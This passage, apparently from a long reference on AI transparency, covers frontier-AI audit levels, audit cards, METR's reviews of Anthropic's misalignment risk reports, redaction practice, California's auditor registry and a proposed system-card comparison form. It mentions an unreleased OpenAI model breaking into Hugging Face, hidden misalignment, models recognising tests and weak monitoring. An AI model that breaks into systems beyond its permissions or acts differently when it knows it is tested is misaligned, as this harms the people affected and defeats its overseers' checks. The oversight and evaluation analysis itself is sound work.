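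Even when the facts are right, a developer can interpret them in its own favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. In the letter, the company attributed the break-ins to a misconfigured test rather than to misaligned goals, meaning goals that the developers didn't intend the model to have. An outside expert who reads the transcripts can weigh both explanations instead of seeing only the one that the developer chose to put on a form.

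### Four levels of assurance

Investors rely on auditors who examine a company's confidential accounts and publish a conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something similar for AI. Their auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Because some audits go much deeper than others, the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

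| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a reader can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | More about risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
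| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, with checks across the company's systems and processes | Still more about the whole company, but not that it was honest | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect serious deception | That the company did not deceive the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

No audit can yet reach the top level, so every current conclusion depends partly on the developer's honesty. Differences in level also affect comparisons between developers. If auditors find no problems at one developer in an AAL-1 audit and two minor problems at another in an AAL-2 audit, the first developer isn't necessarily safer, because its auditors saw less.

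To reach the higher levels, auditors need access to the model's internals, the training process, records of the company's computing use, governance records and staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They want auditors to examine the whole company because an audit of released products alone would miss dangers that arise before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not been released.

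An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of the work and a stake in the proposal.

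In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the focus on auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can check whether a filter stopped 99 percent of attacks in a named test, but can't check whether a company's monitoring is "robust" until someone defines the word. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do. This approach is compatible with auditing, and precise disclosure fields would help with both by giving auditors and scientists definite claims to test.

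### What an audit card records

An assurance level tells readers roughly how deep an audit went, but not who paid for it or how long it took. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a short record of such details, which an auditor could publish separately or a developer could add to its system card. (Leon Staufer also led the AI Agent Index.) They drew the fields from 25 earlier works on evaluating AI. They then scored 20 reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside testers, giving 0 for no information on a field, 1 for a minimum and 2 for a full account:

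| Field | What the auditor should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What the audit covered, its purpose, and what would make it out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | The procedures and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditor could see and use, with or without safeguards, and the time, computing power and funding available | 0.35 |
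| Integrity | How the auditor was chosen and who paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to request a correction | 1.10 |

The reports scored lowest on the fields that readers most need to judge an auditor's independence. Only three of the 20 gave any information about how auditors were selected or paid, and all three were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google. None of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored a point on this. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025. The scores measure only how much each report disclosed, so a report on excellent testing could still score zero.

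Suppose a weak safety case has a 30 percent chance of satisfying any one reviewer. A developer that commissioned three separate reviews and published only the best would have a favourable one about 66 percent of the time. The reviewer who wrote it could be honest and might not know about the others. An audit card should therefore state whether the developer approached other auditors about the same question.

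Readers also need to know who controlled publication. If a developer can block a review, the published reviews may give too favourable a picture, just as the published antidepressant trials did. This power is a problem even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't tell. The remedy from medicine would work here too: the auditor and the developer could announce each audit when it begins, so that readers would notice if no report followed.

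### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. At 186 pages, it covers February to July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", whereas its previous report had called it "very low". Anthropic bases this rating on eight claims, which deal with three main questions:

- **Could its models do great harm unnoticed?** Anthropic claims that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities".
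- **Are they misaligned?** It considers hidden, severe misalignment that affects everything a model does "very unlikely". It accepts that some misalignment is known and that more might appear only in certain contexts, but expects little harm from either.
- **Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe?** It considers this "likely" for known misalignment and for the kind that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" for hidden misalignment that affects everything.

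The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

The structure matters because some claims are more important to the conclusion than others. Anthropic itself would have only moderate confidence in its safeguards if a model were misaligned throughout and the company hadn't noticed. Its low rating therefore depends heavily on showing either that such misalignment is absent or that the models aren't capable enough to exploit it.

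In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

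These two judgments are consistent. A model that wanted to escape human control would be badly misaligned, but it would pose little risk of catastrophe if it couldn't carry out a long plan without being caught. But a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities holds only until those capabilities improve. Less than three weeks after METR published its review, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2, a newer model that the conclusion doesn't cover. More of the July rating might have carried over to it if the rating had been based on strong evidence of good alignment or strong safeguards.

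Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is more serious than a complaint about missing details, because readers learn nothing from a method that gives a low rating whether the risk is high or low.

More evidence may not solve this problem. Anthropic supports its claim about hidden misalignment with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Suppose four such checks would each miss a dangerous flaw half the time. All four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time if they failed for unrelated reasons, but half the time if they all failed for the same reason, perhaps because the model recognised when someone was testing it. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations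 of its analysis, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal report, which included some examples left out of the public version. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report did admit some failures, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights one in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored. But even a careful reader of the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly. If a rival published equally good evidence about its own monitoring and nobody outside had seen its internal report, readers would not know whether to make the same correction.

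Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review of the text. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier report in May, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. An evaluator that has disagreed with a company in public is more credible when it agrees, although one whose work the company could not veto or redact would be more credible still.

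### Anthropic's account and the new terms

Five days before METR published its October review, Anthropic announced a different arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic writes that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the confidential material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should have no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

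*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto what they publish. But it can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The six also work on Anthropic's equipment, so they depend on the company operationally to some extent. If Anthropic withdrew their access, METR could still publish, but it would know much less.

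METR published the first results on 5 November, about AI that speeds up AI research. The contrast with its October review shows how much the terms can vary between two audits of the same company by the same auditor:

| | October review of misalignment | November work on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
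| Anthropic's power to block publication | Yes | No, under the terms announced in October |
| Anthropic's power to redact | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| Redactions made | None | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main assessment |
| METR's conclusion | Risk was low, mainly because capabilities were limited | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

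The number of redactions helps readers judge openness only alongside a description of the auditor's access. The October review had fewer redactions, but METR had seen far less for that review, so Anthropic had less to remove.

Drawing on this deeper access, METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own rules. A developer and an auditor can therefore agree on the overall risk but disagree about whether a promised response is due, so readers need their views on both questions.

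### When an outsider vouches for redacted text

Some redactions are plainly justified, such as removing the exact method of getting past a filter, but others are harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". There may be a safety reason for this secrecy, since faster progress by rivals could make AI more dangerous. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

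A named third party can read the full text and tell the public how much the redactions matter. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage by AI, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it could compare what Anthropic knew with what the public would see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also covers both the redactions and the argument.

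The wording of an outside reviewer's statement about redactions determines what readers can infer from it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore largely ignore those redactions. The statement also means the same thing for each company, because one organisation made it about all four.

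The statement about the November assessment is much less reassuring. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and provides a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction powers and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, METR could have published the same conclusions, and readers would not have known how little of the evidence they could see.

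Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to be able to check the evaluators' scientific judgment. Published evidence lets rival companies copy each other's safety methods, brings in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Cotra says METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came close to allowing such checks, since it described its methods in an appendix, although it didn't share the prompts or code.

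The November assessment supports Cotra's case. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret it. Other scientists might have helped, but they couldn't see the evidence. Vouching works best when the hidden material is easy to interpret, such as a list of dangerous prompts, and worst when experts who have read it are still unsure what it means.

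For each important redaction, a useful statement would give the kind of material removed, the developer's reason for removing it, who read it in full, and whether it made the risk look higher or lower. That last item would have especially helped readers of Anthropic's public report in August, because the removed examples made the company's monitoring look weaker to METR than the public evidence suggested.

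### California's register of auditors

If readers have to trust auditors, someone has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and industry.

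California has adopted part of this idea. It enacted SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). According to a press release on the California Senate website, the law takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency. Under the scheme, "independent verification organizations", which must have appropriate expertise, will assess AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second bill, AB 1405, at the same time. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

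Developers can skip audits altogether under both laws' voluntary schemes, but MLex (2026) expects the laws to be a first step towards compulsory audits. The laws could also be useful in Illinois, which will require yearly audits from 2028, because developers will need qualified people to carry them out.

CIO Dive describes a verification organisation's task as assessing whether AI systems comply with state law. Developers that set themselves different standards could therefore all pass, as with the audits in Illinois. An earlier version of SB 813 addressed this more directly. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, a new commission would have set one standard for legal compliance and a more advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it.

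The agency could make the scheme more useful for comparison by requiring an audit card with every certificate. Registration shows that an auditor is qualified, but not how long the audit took or whether the auditor worked in the company's offices or only read its summary.

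## One comparison form applied to three current system cards

The form below combines fifteen fields from the earlier sections. The combination is original to this reference, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. A developer would fill in one form per risk for each model. Where it had no answer to give, it would write "not measured", "not set" or "withheld" and explain why, so that readers would not have to guess what an empty cell meant.

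| Field | What the developer enters | Section that gives the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and uses | The model version, the products and customers covered, and whether staff use counts | Common units and reporting boundaries |
| 2. Dates | The first and last day of testing, and the release date | Reporting test results |
| 3. Threat | The attacker's skill and resources, and the kind of weapon | Comparing risk thresholds |
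| 4. Test | Its name, version and number of questions | Reporting test results |
| 5. Test conditions | Tools, prompts, attempts, reasoning effort and active safeguards | Reporting test results |
| 6. Score | Correct, incorrect and refused answers, with a margin of error | What the law requires |
| 7. Baseline | The score of experts or of another model on the same questions | Standard tables of benefit and harm |
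| 8. Threshold | The result that would cross it, filed before testing | Comparing risk thresholds |
| 9. Decision | What the company decided, and who decided it | Comparing risk thresholds |
| 10. Safeguard failure rate | Failures, attempts, distinct approaches and testers' hours | Reporting how well safeguards work |
| 11. Remaining risk | The company's judgment, with its main reasons | Checking whether disclosures are true |
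| 12. Outside testers | Their names, pay, time and access | Checking whether disclosures are true |
| 13. Redactions and disagreements | What the company removed, and which reviewers disagreed | Checking whether disclosures are true |
| 14. Changes | What became stricter or looser since the last report | Comparing risk thresholds |
| 15. Incidents | Their number and severity, and the share of use monitored | Reporting how well safeguards work |

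### Three cards from autumn 2026

This section tests the form for the first time, using biological misuse as the risk and three documents published within about six weeks of each other. Anthropic published a card covering Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, along with a company blog post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both published newer cards in November.

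The trial covers only the front of each document: OpenAI's first four sections and its jailbreak tests, Anthropic's executive summary, and Google's table of contents. It leaves out the detailed biology chapters, which begin on page 21 of Google's report and probably after page 71 of OpenAI's card. Later pages may therefore contain detailed information for cells marked "not graded", so the trial can't show that a field is missing from an entire card.

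| Field | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and uses | Not comparable: one model, with rules for use inside the company (section 3) | Not comparable: two products with different safeguards | Not comparable: one model, with a trusted-access programme (page 11) |
| Dates | Comparable: 3 September | Comparable: 1 September | Comparable: October |
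| Threat | Not graded | Not comparable: chemical and biological weapons | Not comparable: radiological and nuclear weapons too (page 21) |
| Threshold | Not graded | Not comparable: two levels, defined in words | Not graded (pages 23 to 28) |
| Decision | Not graded | Not comparable: lower level reached, higher one not | Not graded (page 31) |
| Safeguard failure rate | Not comparable: share of attacks that the model resisted (pages 13 and 14) | Not comparable: "same biological safeguards" as an earlier model | Not graded (pages 57 and 61) |
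| Outside testers | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded (page 30) |
| Changes | Not comparable: log of edits to the card | Not comparable: safeguards unchanged | Not graded |
| Incidents | Not comparable: the Hugging Face break-in (section 3) | Not graded | Not graded |

The other six fields (test, test conditions, score, baseline, remaining risk, and redactions and disagreements) are not graded for any of the three system cards. Of the 45 cells, 3 are comparable, 12 hold information that can't be compared, and 30 are not graded.

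The three comparable cells all give a publication date. That field also covers testing dates, so these opening parts allow a full three-way comparison on half of one field out of fifteen. The biology chapters could raise this minimum considerably, but more pages wouldn't necessarily solve the problems in the 12 cells that can't be compared.

### "The same biological safeguards"

Anthropic's summary describes the safeguards on Fable 5.1 as the same ones it used for an earlier model, Fable 5. Those safeguards had changed since Fable 5 came out in June, though a reader might assume from the summary that they hadn't. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block work such as virology and toxicology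 that could also help an attacker.

The September card presumably refers to the August settings, since those were the latest. The difference matters because the August settings would block about 15 of every 100 biology requests that the June settings blocked. Whether the change was sensible depends on how many of the other 85 requests were harmful, which the percentage doesn't show. The form needs a date for the safeguards as well as for the tests.

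Readers also have to distinguish between the two Anthropic products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A failure rate for Fable would therefore be of little use in estimating the risk from someone who had stolen an approved customer's Mythos account.

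### How sure the developer is

Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of its two biological thresholds, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. It had reached the same decision about Mythos 5 in June, but called that decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

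The September wording is calmer, but neither phrase belongs to a scale, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic became more confident or only described the same doubt differently. The company would state which it was in the changes field, along with any new evidence it had.

MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision, knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than the RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. So if Anthropic did become more confident, the reason was probably not a new automated test, though it might have been Anthropic's human-run tests.

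### A rating that dropped out of the overview

OpenAI's card opens with the seven "most important things to know" about the safety of the launch, none of which is a biological rating. In the introduction to its GPT-5.6 card two months earlier, OpenAI rated all three models in that family High for biological and chemical risk. The two GPT-6.2 models received the same rating in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

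GPT-6 Astra came between them, so it was almost certainly rated High for biological danger too. OpenAI probably left that rating out of the overview because it hadn't changed, and because Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks was bigger news. Someone who compared only the two introductions could conclude that the biological danger had gone away. A standard form would list the rating in the same place every time, even when it wasn't newsworthy.

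Even when every company states its rating, readers can be misled by similar names for different levels. OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Level" as its general term for misuse thresholds, and in 2025 the company defined its first biological one as helping attackers with low to medium resources. A Google model that reached a "critical" level could therefore be closer to an OpenAI model rated High than to one rated Critical. Google's report also assesses a "tracked" level (page 28), which makes it even harder to match levels by name.

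### Jailbreak scores that depend on the question

OpenAI's jailbreak figures are the most detailed in the trial. OpenAI ran two kinds of test, both on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product.

The first uses a fixed set of attack prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI reports the share the model refused, with a 95 percent confidence interval. Attacker models wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower partly for this reason.

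The bias can be enormous. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally robust, and each fails on a random 2 percent of attacks. If testers collect only the prompts that beat the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new one will refuse about 98 percent. OpenAI's set is surely less extreme. Half of its prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which is a good check on whether the training generalises but doesn't remove the disadvantage to the older models. A rival's model would probably look better than Sol on these prompts for the same reason.

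In the second test, attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their approach as they go. OpenAI reports the result for different numbers of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A developer can describe one safeguard with very different figures, depending on how many attempts it allows. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of working:

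| Attempts allowed | Chance that the safeguard holds every time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent |
| 100 | 13 percent |

Three developers with equally good safeguards could honestly publish figures of 98, 82 and 13 percent, depending on how many attempts they count and whether they test the model or the product. The failure-rate field should therefore specify the numbers of attempts, say 1 and 100, and require separate results for the model and the product.

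### Corrections after publication

On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. Any comparison that had copied the original scores would have been wrong. The card's log records the correction, and each form should likewise show the date of the version a reader is using.

OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests that month. It kept the original results in the main text and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can compare results from the old and new tests.

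For other tests, OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders and questions change. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the scores on July's form from those on September's, even within one company. To measure a change, a developer has to rerun the previous model under the new conditions, as OpenAI does for several tests. It must also state which version of that model it used, since OpenAI's comparison figures may come from versions later than the ones it launched.

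### Which tests counted

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests under headings: those that inform the High rating, those that inform the Critical rating, and "additional informational assessments". The headings fill half of the threshold field by showing which tests counted towards which decision. To fill the other half, OpenAI would have to add the score that would have changed the decision.

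Some of the card's newer tests also show why the number of questions matters. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model had to answer yes or no and got 15 of 21 right, its score would be 71 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 50 to 86 percent. Another model would need to score much higher or lower before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, so it presumably had little effect on the rating.

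### A form that an outside tester could fill

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is much closer to a complete form. For its main virology test, the entries would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and uses | One pre-release model, tested with full production safeguards, with the biology classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards |
| Dates | Access on 26 October, final report on 13 November, release on 17 November |
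| Test | Virology Capabilities Test, full set, including questions with images |
| Test conditions | Classifiers off, at least ten runs, refused answers excluded |
| Score | About 61 percent |
| Baseline | 21.6 percent for experts |
| Safeguard failure rate | None on a separate test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, with production safeguards on |
| Outside tester | SecureBio, which chose its own methods after suggestions from OpenAI on getting the model's best performance |

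An outside tester can fill in these eight fields, but only the developer can supply most of the other seven, such as the threshold, the decision and the number of incidents.

Listing the test conditions beside each score can keep readers from mistaking a small gap for progress. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio tested four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model and different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59 to 62 percent. A 3-point gap between two models is therefore weak evidence that one knows more virology. On the task of evading DNA suppliers' checks, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards did slightly worse than its predecessor, scoring 69.8 percent against 72.8.

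Some scores can't be interpreted without a baseline. In another SecureBio test, an agent has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent. A score above 100 percent makes sense only if 100 percent is the published tool's performance, as it seems to be here.

SecureBio, a third party, also ran the virology test on Anthropic's models, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to GPT-6.2 Astra. Because SecureBio used the same questions for both developers, readers can compare OpenAI and Anthropic on this one field. The scores leave out refused questions, so they indicate what the models know, not how much help an ordinary user could get.

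### Which fields separate careful developers from careless ones

A field can separate strong risk management from weak only if a careless developer would struggle to fill it with a good answer. By that standard, the fifteen fields fall into three groups:

| Group | Fields | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Could separate strong from weak | Threshold, safeguard failure rate, outside testers, redactions and disagreements, changes, incidents | A good answer takes real work, or gives outsiders something they can contradict |
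| Mostly show thorough paperwork | Version and uses, dates, threat, test, test conditions, baseline | Anyone who keeps records can fill them in |
| Describe the model or the company's opinion | Score, decision, remaining risk | They depend on how capable the model is, or on the company's judgment of itself |

The fields in the second group are still necessary, since nobody can interpret a score without them, but a developer shouldn't get much credit for filling them in.

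Readers are most likely to misinterpret the score field. A high score on a virology test means that the model can answer many questions about viruses correctly. That is a reason for stronger safeguards, but it doesn't mean that the company manages risk badly. A company with a weak model could get a low score, which would look safe, and have no safeguards.

Ratings don't separate developers much either. OpenAI rated its flagship models High for biology in July and again in November, and Anthropic placed its models between CB-1 and CB-2 in both June and September. These categories are so broad that a model can improve substantially without changing category. Readers can still use them to see which safeguards should apply, so the useful comparison is between the rating and the failure rate of the safeguards it requires.

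This grouping is a judgment and could be wrong. Researchers could check it in two steps. First, several people would fill in the form independently from the same cards, as the Transparency Index researchers did with their indicators. Then the researchers would test whether the six fields in the first group predict what outsiders find later. FAR.AI's July tests could serve as a trial, because two of the four models withstood its attacks and the other two didn't. If forms based only on documents from before July didn't distinguish those pairs, that would suggest the form measures documentation rather than resistance to attack. Four models are far too few to prove that the form works, but a failure would be enough to cast doubt on it.

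### How a careless developer could fill it well

Suppose that one developer wants a good-looking form and another wants to find its own weaknesses:

| Field | Careless developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 80 percent on a test where its model scored 60 in rehearsal | "Not set", with an explanation |
| Safeguard failure rate | 0 of 3,000 attempts | 12 of 1,000 attempts |
| Outside testers | One firm, no concerns | Two firms, one of which disagrees with the company |
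| Changes | None | Two filters loosened, with reasons |
| Incidents | None | Four |

Every entry in the first column can be true. The careless developer took its 3,000 attempts from an old list of jailbreaks that its model had already learned to refuse. It gave the outside firm two days and one narrow question. It checks only 5 percent of its traffic for misuse. If 20 incidents had occurred at random across all its traffic, the developer would have a 36 percent chance of finding none (0.95²⁰).

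A reader can catch most of this from the details given with each entry: the number of distinct approaches, the testers' hours, the outside firm's access and the share of use monitored. Nobody should turn the form into a score by counting filled cells or low numbers, because the careful developer would score worse.

The threshold is harder to police. Filing it before the official tests prevents a company from moving it afterwards, but a company that has already run the test privately can choose a threshold to suit the results. Outsiders would need expertise that the form can't supply to judge whether 80 percent is sensible. Some developers will also write "not set" out of laziness rather than honesty. If a company enters "not set" for several models in a row without explaining what it has tried, readers can reasonably count it against the company.

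### What it would cost to fill

Writing the form is cheap. If two people spent three hours on each field, one form would take 90 hours of work. At $150 an hour, this comes to $13,500, or $54,000 for four separate risks. These are rough guesses, but $54,000 is only about 0.01% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which most duties in the three state laws begin. The total would have to be many times larger to be a significant expense for a company of that size.

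The form would save readers much more time than developers would spend filling it in. At about 40 words a field, a completed form would have 600 words and take two and a half minutes to read, while OpenAI's Astra card would take nearly two hours by Free Systems' word count. Outsiders now condense system cards themselves, as Campsie and colleagues did for their trading cards, and each has to start again from the full documents.

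Doing the work behind the entries takes far more effort than writing them. A developer that has never hired skilled attackers, monitored its traffic or given outside testers access would have to start doing so or enter "not measured". SecureBio's assessment took 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI changed the safeguards partway through in response. A company in a hurry may not want to delay releasing a finished model that long. OpenAI released the model four days after the final report.

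Companies would also have to keep their forms up to date. OpenAI published its Astra and GPT-6.2 cards 75 days apart, and Anthropic published its two autumn cards 69 days apart, so each company would have to fill in a new set of forms about every ten weeks. Each would have to revise the safeguard fields whenever it changed a filter between cards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Updating a few cells is quick if the staff who change the filters tell the staff who keep the form.

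Publishing a few of the form's fields could also help attackers. A failure rate, for example, could show them which product to try first, a risk that FAR.AI's public leaderboard already poses. Developers could delay publishing a bad rate until they had fixed the weakness, as long as they disclosed when they found it and when they fixed it.
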